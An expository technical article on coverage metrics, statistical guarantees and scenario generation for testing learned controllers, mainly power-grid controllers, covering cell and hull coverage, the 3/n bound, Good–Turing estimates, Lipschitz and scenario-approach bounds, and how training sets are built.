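# Coverage Metrics and Scenario Generation for Training and Testing Learned Controllers

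## Learned controllers and the conditions they must handle

A learned controller is a control or decision system whose behaviour comes from fitting a mathematical function, usually a neural network, to data or simulation. Older controllers follow rules that an engineer wrote. Developers have built learned controllers for power grids, aircraft and road vehicles. In each of these settings, the controller will meet an enormous variety of conditions, but developers can train and test it on only a finite number of them. Scenario generation produces these training and test cases, often by simulation. A coverage metric measures how much of a defined space the cases have reached, and the resulting number is called a coverage score. It is hard to judge how much a high score shows about failures that nobody has found yet.

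### Control of a power grid

Human dispatchers watch the world's power grids around the clock (*Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). When a line nears its limit, they can change a generator's output, hold back a wind farm, or switch the connections inside a substation so that the power takes another route. Existing programs can compute a good combination of these measures, but they can be too slow to run repeatedly while an overload develops. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for using learned controllers, which respond quickly because the slow work is done beforehand.

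Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that utilities use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first, but that uneven or unauditable outputs have so far held back wider use. Researchers develop learned grid controllers mostly in simulators. Many use the open benchmark that grew out of the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions. The French grid operator RTE launched these competitions with partners (*Power Grid Topology Control*, 2026).

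In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) trained a controller for a test grid with 14 substations, 20 lines and 5 generators. They used reinforcement learning, in which the controller acts in a simulation, a reward scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the controller so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The simulations used 1,004 series of loads and generator outputs, each 8,064 time steps long, with a tenth held back for testing. Their best version kept the grid running for 98.43% of the available time on average, compared with 10.5% for doing nothing.

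### Operating points, limits and outages

The operating point of a grid is its state at one moment: all the loads (the power that customers draw at each place), all the generator outputs and all the voltages. Physics ties these quantities together. Engineers represent the grid as a set of buses, the nodes where lines, generators and loads meet, and describe each bus by four quantities: the magnitude of its voltage, the voltage's phase angle, and the net active and reactive power entering there. Active power does useful work, while reactive power swings back and forth through the network and affects the voltage. Two of the four quantities are known at each bus. A power-flow simulation finds the other two by requiring that power balance everywhere. For active power the condition, as Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power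 Flow*, set it out, is

pᵢ = |vᵢ| Σⱼ |vⱼ| (Gᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ)

Here pᵢ is the net active power at bus i, |vᵢ| is the voltage magnitude, θᵢⱼ is the difference in phase angle between buses i and j, and G and B are constants that describe the electrical connections. Reactive power obeys a second equation of the same form. Because the equations are nonlinear, conventional solvers solve them iteratively. The voltages determine the flow on every line, and therefore which lines are overloaded.

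An operating point can be balanced and still be unacceptable. *A Dataset Generation Toolbox for Dynamic Security Assessment* (Giraud, Charles and colleagues, 2025) calls a point feasible if it respects all the steady-state limits on voltages and equipment, stable if the grid settles again after a small disturbance, and secure if it is both. A point can be feasible without being stable, or stable without being feasible. The security boundary separates the secure points from the rest. In practice, engineers draw it with a margin, for instance by requiring oscillations to die away at some minimum rate.

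The operating region is the set of operating points that people decide the controller should handle. It may well extend across the security boundary, because a controller meant to relieve overloads has to start from overloaded states.

A grid controller must also handle contingencies, which are losses of a line, a generator or another component. Engineers write N for the complete grid, N-1 for the grid after one loss and N-k for the grid after k simultaneous losses. The N-1 criterion in the European Union's rules for operating transmission grids, published on EUR-Lex, requires the elements still in operation after a contingency to be able to keep operating within the security limits. The rules class simultaneous losses as "exceptional" if they have a common cause and "out-of-range" if they don't.

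The number of possible outage combinations grows quickly with the number of lines. The 20-line test grid of Zetto and colleagues has 20 possible single outages, 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. A grid with 1,000 lines has 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples, and each can occur at any operating point. A scenario is one simulated case, consisting of an operating point and any disturbance applied to it.

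### Neurons and training

A neural network computes its output through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The function's output is the neuron's activation. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

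Suppose a neuron has two inputs, load L and wind output W, each expressed as a fraction of its maximum, and computes max(0, 2L − 3W − 1). At 90% load and 20% wind, its activation is 0.2. At 50% load and 50% wind, the sum is −1.5, so the activation is zero. The neuron is active only when load is high and wind is low. Otherwise it passes zero to the next layer, so even large errors in its outgoing weights would not change the network's output.

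*Closing the Loop* (Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure for training a grid model on simulations. Developers run the physical model on many inputs, record the correct answers, and adjust the neural network's weights until its answers come close to them. They fit the weights on one part of the data, the training data, and use a second part, the validation data, to choose between candidate designs. They keep the test data apart to estimate how the finished model will perform.

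The inputs can also come from recorded data. *Learning to Optimally Dispatch Power* (2025) presents national grid data at ten-minute resolution from March 2021 to October 2023, 135,504 points in all. The recorded generator outputs follow seasonal patterns, which the synthetic comparison set lacks because its outputs are drawn from a uniform random distribution. But grids run in stable conditions nearly all the time, so, as Giraud and colleagues point out, recorded data contain few of the critical states that a security assessment most needs. Random sampling can reach such states in principle, but *Constrained Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Representative Power Flow Datasets* (2025) notes that the number of samples needed to cover the feasible region grows exponentially with grid size.

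### Wrong outputs without an alarm

A trained network returns an output for any input, but the fitting procedure does not check that output at states far from the training data. A good test score offers little protection if the test data have the same gaps. Stiasny and colleagues warn of this case, in which a model performs excellently on its test set but very poorly in use, and call the result a "mistaken overtrusting" of the model.

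Average error can also hide large errors on individual cases. *GENCO* (2026) compares neural power-flow solvers on intact grids, on grids with one or two outages, and on cases close to having no feasible solution. Every solver had very large worst-case errors, often several times the grid's mean apparent power (the combined size of active and reactive power).

A network can sometimes handle unfamiliar input, and varied training data seems to help when the variation resembles what the network will later encounter. Sanghi and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which training on N-1 cases improved performance on the harder N-2 cases. In their own experiments, however, models trained jointly on grids of 30, 57 and 118 buses still performed worse on an unseen 500-bus grid than models trained directly on that grid.

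*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large class of networks can be nearly certain of their answers on inputs unlike any they were trained on. A ReLU network splits the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. A straight line outward from the origin eventually enters a region and never leaves it. From there on, the network's scores for the possible answers change at constant rates. Unless the top rates are equal, the gap between the leading score and the others keeps growing, and the softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities, turns that gap into near certainty. If the scores for "switch" and "wait" grow as 2t and 1.5t with distance t, the confidence in switching is 62% at t = 1 and 99.3% at t = 10. A check based only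 on the network's output therefore cannot flag these inputs.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but the load on a real grid is bounded. For grid control, the theorem is therefore a reason for caution about how these formulas extrapolate, not proof of an error at any state the grid can reach. As a remedy, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra output class and proves that arbitrarily high confidence then cannot occur. But a small gap between training cases can also produce a confident mistake, and a controller that outputs a generator setting in megawatts may not attach any confidence to it.

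Test results also depend on how the scenarios were generated. Krame Kadurha and colleagues built a grid controller with no learned decision rule, and it completed 189 of 208 test scenarios on a 118-bus grid. Part of its method was to keep selected lines disconnected, because the benchmark's simulated attacker drops an attack on a region if one of the attackable lines there is already out of service. A storm can damage a region whether or not a line there is already out, so any improvement in the score from this tactic would not carry over to a real grid.

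### The model from software testing

Software testers have long used code coverage, the share of a program that their tests run, to measure how thorough those tests are. *Neuron Coverage-Guided Domain Generalization* (2021) explains the idea through the control-flow graph, a map of all the paths a program might take. Each node is a block of statements, and each edge is a jump from one block to another, as at an if-else branch. Statement coverage counts the statements run during testing, and branch coverage counts the jumps taken.

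Statement coverage is useful because tests cannot expose an error in a statement they never run. But running a statement does not guarantee that a test will expose its errors. For example, a line of code that divides by wind output could work in a thousand tests with some wind and count as fully covered, then crash in the first calm hour.

That line also illustrates the difference between a fault and a failure. A fault is the underlying defect, here the missing check for zero. A failure is an input or scenario on which the system gives a wrong or unsafe output, here any calm hour. One fault can cause thousands of failures, so a long list of failures may come down to very few defects. (Grid engineers also use the word "fault", for a short circuit or a broken conductor.)

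Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because the program is largely matrix arithmetic and almost any input runs all of it. *DeepXplore* (2017) demonstrated this with ten randomly picked inputs per network. They ran 100% of the lines of code in every case, but neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold, never exceeded 34%. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats neuron coverage as the counterpart of statement coverage, and the hope in both cases is that unexercised parts hide errors. It is less clear what counts as a fault in a network, because the defect may be a gap in the training data that affects thousands of weights rather than something a programmer can point to, such as a missing check for zero.

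### A grid in 100 cells

If we describe each operating point of a small grid's controller by two numbers, total load and total wind output, and divide the range of each into ten equal bands, we get 100 cells. A year of hourly records supplies 8,760 points, an average of almost 88 per cell.

Ordinary hours, with moderate load and wind, cluster in the middle, and some corners stay empty. The empty corners include the highest load with the lowest wind, as on a still evening in a hard frost, and the lowest load with the highest wind, as on a stormy holiday night. The records alone cannot show whether the grid can never reach an empty cell or just did not reach it that year.

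British data contain little evidence about still, frosty evenings, when demand for electricity is high and wind output is low. *Estimation of Joint Distribution of Demand and Available Renewables* (Zachary and Dent, 2014) examined seven winters. Demand exceeded the standard measure of a winter's peak on only 30 days, and 28 of those fell in a few spells of weather between December 2008 and December 2010. Because cold weather persists for days, the paper counts each spell as roughly one independent observation. With an assumed 30 gigawatts of installed wind capacity, six days accounted for two thirds of the calculated risk of a shortage. *Using extreme value theory for the estimation of risk metrics* (Wilson and Zachary, 2019) plotted hourly wind against demand for an overlapping set of seven winters. Only very few points, all with high demand and low wind, contributed significantly to the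 risk, and a single observation in that region could shift the estimate considerably.

Two numbers describe an hour only crudely. Two hours in the same cell can differ in where the load is and which lines are in service, so the controller may succeed in one and fail in the other. If the small grid has 20 lines and the developer distinguishes every outage of up to two of them, the 100 cells become 21,100. Stiasny and colleagues warn more generally that ten inputs, each divided into ten parts, already require ten billion simulations.

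A developer who wants to claim coverage must choose what to cover, and there are four main options. The first is described conditions, which are requirements written down in advance, such as "full load, no wind, any one line out". In certification, the written description of the conditions a system is designed for is called its operational design domain. The second is simulated states, where the developer tries to place scenarios in every cell that the grid can physically reach, including cells missing from the records. The third is probability of occurrence, which gives likelier cells more weight. The crowded middle then counts for far more than a corner that the grid enters once in ten years, even if that corner is where blackouts happen. The fourth is the network's internal activity, measured by which neurons the tests activate. A test set drawn only from the middle cells would never activate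 the neuron for high load and low wind.

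## What a finite set of scenarios can prove

The 100-cell grid can show how much a coverage score depends on how it is measured. Suppose the developer rescales load and wind output so that each runs from 0 to 1, which makes the operating region a square and each cell a smaller square with sides of 0.1. The developer tests the controller on four scenarios, one at each corner of the region.

### Measuring coverage of the inputs

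The most direct score is the share of cells that contain at least one scenario. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, define it as

coverage = (required cells that contain a scenario) / (required cells)

The required cells are those left after the developer removes combinations that are impossible or irrelevant to safety. If all 100 cells remain, the four corner scenarios cover 4% of them. One scenario is enough to cover a cell, even if the controller handles it incorrectly, so Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety.

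The score also depends on how the developer defines the cells. With two bands per quantity instead of ten, there are only four cells, and the same four scenarios score 100%. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) gives a driving example in which a data set can reach full coverage immediately because the only categories are "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road".

Unreachable cells have the opposite effect, because a system that can enter only a small part of the space can never score high. Testing until coverage is complete would then never end. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes a rule that avoids this by stopping when additional scenarios barely raise the score. However, the score also levels off when the remaining cells can be reached but rarely are.

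Another measure uses the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the scenarios. Hull coverage measures how far out the scenarios extend but does not detect gaps between them. The hull of the four corner scenarios is the entire square, so hull coverage is 100% even though 96 cells are empty.

The developer can also draw a ball of fixed radius around each scenario and measure how much of the region the balls fill. The radius is the distance over which the developer trusts a test result to hold. In a unit square, fifty discs of radius 0.05 have a combined area of 0.39. At a radius of 0.1, the combined area is 1.57, which is more than the area of the square, because adding the disc areas counts overlaps more than once and includes the parts of discs outside the region. Correcting for both keeps the score at or below 1, but the choice of radius is still arbitrary.

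A fourth measure is the largest distance from any point in the region to its nearest scenario, which the survey of safety validation calls dispersion. If only the corners are tested, the farthest point is the centre, at a distance of 0.71. This measure reveals interior gaps, but it counts a gap that the grid can never enter as much as one it enters every day, and it is hard to compute when there are many quantities. The survey substitutes a score that averages distances from a lattice of reference points, but an average can look good while one large gap remains.

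Finally, the developer can estimate the density of the scenarios with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every scenario and adds up the bumps. The total is high where scenarios are close together and low where they are sparse. Stefani and colleagues cite earlier work that proposes this as a more scalable way to find thinly sampled regions. The developer has to choose the width of the bumps, just like the radius of the balls.

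### The cost of many dimensions

If a developer describes a grid by 20 quantities instead of two and divides each into ten bands, there are 10²⁰ cells. A computer that simulated a million scenarios per second would need more than three million years to visit each cell once. A billion scenarios, all in different cells, would cover one hundred-billionth of them. Stefani and colleagues studied an aircraft collision-avoidance system with only five variables and still had 55 million cells before they simplified the problem.

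Distances also grow with the number of quantities. Even if the developer placed a scenario at the centre of each of the 10²⁰ cells, the corners of a cell would be 0.05 × √20, or about 0.22, from the nearest scenario, which is more than a fifth of the full range of a quantity. Halving that distance with a finer lattice would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as many scenarios.

Most of a high-dimensional region also lies close to its edge. A state is central if every quantity is at least 5% of its range away from both limits. Central states make up 0.9², or 81%, of the region with two quantities, 12% with 20, and less than 0.003% with 100. So if many quantities vary independently and evenly, almost every state has at least one quantity near a limit.

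*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) uses this concentration near the boundary to explain why new points tend to fall outside the convex hull of earlier ones. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) centre an argument about neural networks on this effect in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They define interpolation as handling a point inside the hull of the training data and extrapolation as handling one outside it. They cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lies inside the hull of N earlier points goes to zero if N is below about 2^(d/2)/d, and to one if N is above it. For 100 dimensions, that threshold is about 11 trillion points.

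Their experiments on images showed the same pattern. In one, they passed ImageNet photographs through a trained network and randomly selected some of its 512 internal dimensions. With 10 dimensions, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. The share fell to 26% with 20 dimensions and 1% with 30.

Real data do not spread evenly, but the number of samples needed to keep new points inside the hull can still grow exponentially. Balestriero and colleagues tested data that lie along a single curve and found that the number grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the curve. A grid's states would form such a curve through 20-dimensional space if all 20 of its quantities depended only on the hour of the day. A modest number of scenarios could trace that curve, but new points could still fall outside the scenarios' hull.

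Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the hull should be drawn in a different space. A new state can lie between two training states along a curve but off the straight line that joins them. Bonnasse-Gahot therefore flattened such curves with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder needed only four to eight numbers to represent the 128 neurons in the last hidden layer of several image classifiers while preserving their accuracy. In this compressed space, the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

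The two papers disagree about which dimensions matter, but both reject hull membership as a guide to performance. Balestriero and colleagues note that networks do well on test images outside the hull. Bonnasse-Gahot found that a test image's closeness to training images predicted a correct answer better than whether it lay inside the hull. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also reports that all test images fall outside the training hull but that the extrapolation is limited. All this evidence is from image classification, where test and training images come from the same collection.

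Some evidence suggests that normal grid operation has a simple structure. In *Learning for Constrained Optimization*, Misra, Roald and Ng (2018) simulated 15 test grids with 3 to 1,951 buses. They varied the loads at random around a forecast, computed the cheapest safe dispatch each time, and recorded which limits were binding, for instance one generator at its maximum and one line at its rating. When the loads followed a normal distribution, 11 of the 15 grids, including the largest, showed ten or fewer distinct combinations of binding limits.

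However, the loads had a standard deviation of only 3%, and no lines failed. The structure may well not hold in an emergency. The loads of neighbouring towns usually rise and fall together with the weather and the time of day, but not after a storm has blacked out one of the towns. A developer who samples only the few dimensions along which the system varies in normal operation would miss such a state.

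### Scenarios without a failure

A statistical guarantee can avoid these geometric problems. Suppose a developer draws n scenarios independently, with the same probabilities as in real operation, and the controller passes all of them. If its true probability of failure per scenario is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

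(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Three hundred scenarios without a failure therefore support a limit of 1% on the failure probability, and a limit of one in a million takes about three million. The formula does not include the number of dimensions, so three million scenarios are enough whether the grid has two quantities or two thousand.

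The same arithmetic applies to road vehicles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a RAND Corporation calculation that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the same distance. The RAND report itself, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, concludes that test driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence, because existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive far enough.

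*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list about system safety, objects that this calculation uses only a car's mileage. Developers take many precautions before a car goes on the road, so the post argues that it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence they already had. Counting that earlier confidence can reduce the mileage required, but only as far as the evidence behind it is sound.

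A perfect record is also hard to achieve, even for a controller that meets the requirement. Suppose the requirement is at most one failure per million scenarios and the true rate is half that. In three million scenarios, the developer should expect 1.5 failures, and the chance of seeing none is only 22%. The developer can plan a larger test that allows some failures, using the formula for test size in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026). For a 5% chance of passing a controller that just misses the requirement and a 5% chance of rejecting this good one, the formula requires about 32 million scenarios.

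The 3/n limit applies to the failure rate averaged over all conditions. Suppose windless, frosty evenings make up one scenario in 10,000. Three million scenarios would include about 300 of them, so the limit for those evenings is 3/300, or 1%. A controller could fail on one in 200 of these evenings and still meet the overall requirement of one failure in a million scenarios.

The scenarios must also be independent. Hours within the same spell of weather are not independent, as with the cold spells that Zachary and Dent counted. If a year held 50 independent spells, a year without failures would support a limit of about 6% per spell, not 3/8,760 per hour. The developer must settle on the controller before drawing the test scenarios. If the developer retrains the controller on a scenario it failed, the old scenarios are no longer an independent test of the new version.

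### The probability of unseen cells

The 3/n limit requires a verdict on every scenario. A related method, from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates how much of the operating conditions the scenarios have missed, using only a count of how often each cell occurred. If n independent draws hit f₁ cells exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the total probability of all unseen cells is f₁/n. For example, if 10,000 draws hit 300 cells exactly once, the estimate is 3%.

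This works because any of the 10,000 draws can be set aside and treated as a new one. The other 9,999 missed its cell if and only if that cell was hit exactly once. This is true for 300 of the draws, so a new draw should also land in a previously unhit cell about 3% of the time.

The estimate gives little information about the number of unseen cells, and it can differ enormously from the share of cells covered. In a space of 10²⁰ cells, 10,000 draws cover practically none, but the cells they do cover may account for 97% of the probability because a grid keeps returning to the same few conditions.

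Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, note that the Good–Turing estimator's systematic error shrinks in proportion to 1/n and its typical overall error in proportion to 1/√n. They also developed a search algorithm that constructs a separate estimator for each sample, with about 80% of Good–Turing's mean squared error. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts Good–Turing's worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61/n. For 10,000 draws, that is a root-mean-square error of about 0.8 percentage points, which is tolerable for an estimate of 3%.

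The error in a Good–Turing estimate of the unseen probability is not tolerable if the developer cares about conditions with a total probability of one in a million. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator can be accurate relative to the size of the unseen probability for every possible distribution. If no cell was hit exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, but rare cells may still exist. The estimate also depends on the choice of cells, and is 100% if they are so fine that no two draws share one.

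*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies these ideas to software testing by treating each distinct program behaviour as a species and each test as the capture of one animal. If a failure would count as a new species and no test has yet failed, the next test is at most as likely to fail as it is to reveal a new species. The estimated probability of discovering a new species is therefore an estimated upper bound on the remaining risk.

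For a learned controller, this argument works only if the developer classifies scenarios by what happens in them. If the classes are ranges of load and wind, the controller can still fail in a class that the developer has tested many times.

Böhme also warns of bias when the testing tool is adaptive, meaning that it chooses new inputs based on earlier results. This violates the formula's assumption of independent draws from one distribution. In 8.2 months of total running time on six programs, the estimates still had reasonably low bias with one adaptive tool. That is encouraging, but the mathematical guarantee still does not cover searches that steer towards a controller's failures.

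Misra and colleagues estimated the total probability of unseen grid patterns more directly. After collecting a set of patterns, they drew at least 13,259 further samples and measured the share that showed a pattern outside the set. They stopped when this share fell below 1%. Under their settings, the patterns found by then account for at least 95% of the probability, with 99% confidence. Most of the grids met the stopping condition within 200 samples, not counting the further samples used to check it.

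A 240-bus grid never met the stopping criterion. After 22,000 samples had produced 2,993 different patterns, about 8% of new samples still showed an unfamiliar one. Misra and colleagues suspect that this grid model is atypical because it was simplified from a larger one. Without tracking how often new patterns appeared, a developer might have mistaken almost 3,000 patterns for thorough coverage.

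### A guarantee from smoothness

Statistical limits allow rare failures. To bound the worst error anywhere in the operating region, a developer needs an assumption about what happens between the tested points. The usual one is that the error cannot change faster than a fixed rate L, called a Lipschitz constant. If e(x) is the size of the controller's error at operating point x, this means that for any two points x and y

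|e(x) − e(y)| ≤ L × distance(x, y)

Let r be the largest distance from any point in the region to its nearest tested point, the dispersion described above. Every x then has a tested point xᵢ within distance r, so

e(x) ≤ e(xᵢ) + L × r ≤ (worst tested error) + L × r

Suppose the controller sets a generator's output, its worst error in the tests was 1 megawatt, and L is 20 megawatts per unit of distance. If every point in the region is within 0.05 of a test, the error is at most 2 megawatts everywhere in the region. With tests only at the four corners of the square, r is 0.71 and the limit rises to about 15 megawatts. For the grid with 20 quantities, the limit would be about 5.5 megawatts even with one test at the centre of each of the 10²⁰ cells.

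This guarantee is the only one in this section that covers every point, but the constant L is hard to obtain. The error is the difference between the controller's output and the correct output, so L must account for how fast each can change. A developer can calculate an upper bound on the network's rate of change from its weights, but such bounds are often far too large to be useful. The steepest change in error between two tested points can't be used as L, because the error may change faster elsewhere.

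Sudden jumps are a more basic obstacle. When a line trips, the correct action can change abruptly, and no finite L describes that change. The developer therefore needs a separate guarantee for each combination of outages, which means 211 guarantees for a grid of 20 lines with up to two out. The same problem arises if e(x) measures the final result of a simulation in which protection equipment disconnects overloaded lines, because a tiny increase in load can start a cascade.

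### Scenarios used in the design

The 3/n limit does not apply to the scenarios on which a developer tuned the controller, since passing them is no surprise. The scenario approach from control theory provides a guarantee for this situation. Suppose an engineer chooses d numbers, such as the reserve to hold at each of ten power plants, so as to minimize the cost while meeting every limit in N sampled scenarios. Let V be the probability that the resulting design violates a limit in a new scenario. The standard result is the Campi–Garatti bound, named after the researchers Marco Campi and Simone Garatti. Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026), in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, state it as

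P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N − i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1

Here ε is the violation probability the engineer will accept, and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. With a single number to choose, the sum has only the term (1 − ε)ᴺ, which gives the 3/n limit. Each additional number adds a term and makes the sum larger, because it gives the design another way to fit the particular scenarios in the sample.

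To keep the chance of an unlucky sample below β, it is enough to take

N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + d)

With ten numbers to choose, an accepted violation probability of 1% and β of one in a million, this gives about 4,800 scenarios. Lowering β to one in a billion raises the number only to about 6,100. Lowering ε raises it much more, since N grows in proportion to 1/ε.

The bound holds for any probability distribution, but only under conditions listed in *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013). The scenarios must be independent draws from one distribution, and the design problem must be convex and have a unique solution for every possible sample. Convexity means, among other things, that if two designs meet the limits in a scenario, any blend of the two also meets them.

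Training a neural network is not a convex problem, because averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a bad one. The bound therefore does not apply to the weights of a typical learned controller. It can apply to a few settings that an engineer adjusts after training, such as a safety margin, if that smaller problem is convex and the engineer draws fresh scenarios for it. *Probabilistic feasibility guarantees for solution sets to uncertain variational inequalities* (2020) describes a version of the approach that covers more general decisions and assesses the risk after the solution is known.

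Zieglmeier and colleagues apply the approach inside a controller that computes its next action from recorded data. During operation, the controller stores the differences between its predictions and the measurements. At each step it draws scenarios from these stored errors and chooses an action that keeps the system within its limits in all of them. In simulations of a Boeing 747 and of two connected water tanks, it violated limits much less often than the same controller without scenarios. The guarantee depends on future errors resembling the stored ones.

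### When operating conditions change

The statistical results all assume that future conditions follow the same probabilities as the sampled ones. Wiesbrock shows how much this matters with an image classifier that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is 90.7%. Either tester could have calculated this figure by weighting the cat and dog results in that proportion.

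A similar argument shows what happens to the 3/n limit. Write P_old(x) for the probability of operating point x during testing and P_new(x) for its probability later. Let W be the largest value of P_new(x)/P_old(x) anywhere in the operating region. The new failure probability is the sum of P_new(x) over all points where the controller fails. Since P_new(x) is never more than W × P_old(x),

new failure probability ≤ W × old failure probability

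The 95% limit therefore becomes 3W/n. Suppose households switch to electric heating, and the probability of states with very high load and little wind rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100, while no other state becomes more than 100 times as likely. Then W is 100, and three million scenarios without a failure support a limit of only one in 10,000, instead of one in a million. The developer would need 300 million scenarios drawn with the old probabilities to restore the original limit.

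The same factor applies to the other statistical results. A Good–Turing estimate of 3% unseen probability could become 30% if W is 10, and once W exceeds about 33, the bound reaches 100% and rules nothing out. In the scenario approach, an accepted violation probability of ε can rise to W × ε. These worst cases arise only if the failures or unseen cells are exactly the conditions that have become more common. But W is hard to know, because it depends on the old probabilities of the rarest states, for which there is the least data.

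Developers must also compute the ratio from complete operating points. If they use only load and wind, the ratio will not reflect a change within a cell, such as the closure of a power plant that used to run on still evenings.

Where the old sampling gave a state zero probability, W is infinite and the limit no longer applies. No number of successful scenarios elsewhere can replace a test of that state, and re-weighting cannot help because there is no result to weight. Wiesbrock therefore requires test data for every class of conditions that occurs with a non-negligible probability. Importance sampling, which draws dangerous cases more often than they occur and then corrects for it, must similarly be able to produce every kind of failure.

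The Lipschitz guarantee contains no probabilities, so it still holds if some states become more or less common. It fails if the operating region expands beyond the tested points, because the largest distance r then grows. It also fails if the grid changes. For example, a new line alters the flows, so an action that was correct in the old tests may be wrong at the same loads and generator outputs.

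One response is to keep collecting scenarios during operation. The adaptive version of the controller by Zieglmeier and colleagues does this by adding recent prediction errors to its store, so that the scenarios follow changes in noise and disturbances. This suits gradual change, but when a condition occurs for the first time, the store contains no errors from it.

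## Training sets built from sampled loads and outages

Bounding failure rates requires scenarios. Developers have to create most of them, because recorded data contain few outages and even fewer emergencies. They usually start with a model of one grid, change it at random many thousands of times, and use a solver to compute the voltages and flows each time. Every choice in this process affects which states can appear in the data.

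Many recent data sets of this kind are used to train neural networks to calculate power flows or find the cheapest dispatch. These networks can quickly check what a proposed action would do, although they are not controllers. Developers of grid controllers build their scenarios in much the same way.

### From a base case to a training example

A base case is a file that lists a grid's buses, lines and generators, their electrical properties and limits, and one set of loads and generator outputs. Most research groups use public test grids. A common one is the IEEE 118-bus grid, which has 99 loads and 186 lines, including transformers.

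*PF∆* (Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues, 2025) introduces a data set of the same name, with 859,800 examples from six grids of 14 to 2,000 buses. For each ordinary example, a program draws new loads, shuffles the generators' costs and removes up to two components. It then runs an AC optimal power flow, a calculation that finds the cheapest generator settings that serve the loads. The program discards the case if the solver fails. Otherwise, it stores the inputs with the solved voltages, angles and flows, which are the correct answers for training.

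The costs determine which power plants run. Rivera and colleagues criticize earlier data sets for containing only generator settings close to the cheapest ones. A real grid leaves its cheapest dispatch as soon as a large plant trips, so a model trained on those data sets would lack training examples from the hours that follow.

Other groups vary the generators less. Jadhav, Sevak and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Power Flow Estimation with Topology-Aware Gated Graph Neural Networks*, keep the generators' voltage settings fixed and let the generator at one bus, the slack bus, make up any difference between supply and demand. In these data, the extra power for a load increase therefore comes from that bus alone.

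The type of solver also limits what the data can contain. In *Study Design and Demystification of Physics Informed Neural Networks for Power Flow*, Leyli-abadi, Marot and Picault (2025) generate their data with the DC approximation, which fixes every voltage at its nominal magnitude and ignores reactive power. This makes the calculation fast and simple, but it means the data can include overloaded lines and not low voltages.

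Some labels require a further simulation. In *A Unified Power-Grid Representation for Reuse Across Network Structures and Computational Tasks*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) label grid states as stable or unstable after a short circuit by simulating 12 seconds of each event. They check, among other things, whether the generators' angles have drifted 500 degrees apart.

### Ways to draw the loads

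Recorded loads are the most realistic because they preserve the links between towns, hours and seasons. But, as the British winters showed, they may contain only a few independent cold spells. They also predate new data centres and electric heating.

A common shortcut is to multiply each load in the base case by a random factor within a fixed band. Jadhav and colleagues use factors between 0.6 and 1.4 and describe the result as capturing peak and off-peak hours as well as the seasons. That is true only if the loads move together. If every load has its own independent factor, the high and low draws largely cancel. For n equal loads with factors spread evenly between 1 − a and 1 + a, the standard deviation of the total load, as a fraction of its base value, is

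a / √(3n)

With a = 0.4 and 99 loads, this is 2.3%. The total load then stays within 5% of its base value in about 95% of the examples, even though each town's load varies by up to 40%. Such a data set would not include a winter peak or a summer night. On the 100-cell grid, nearly all the points would fall in one or two of the ten load bands.

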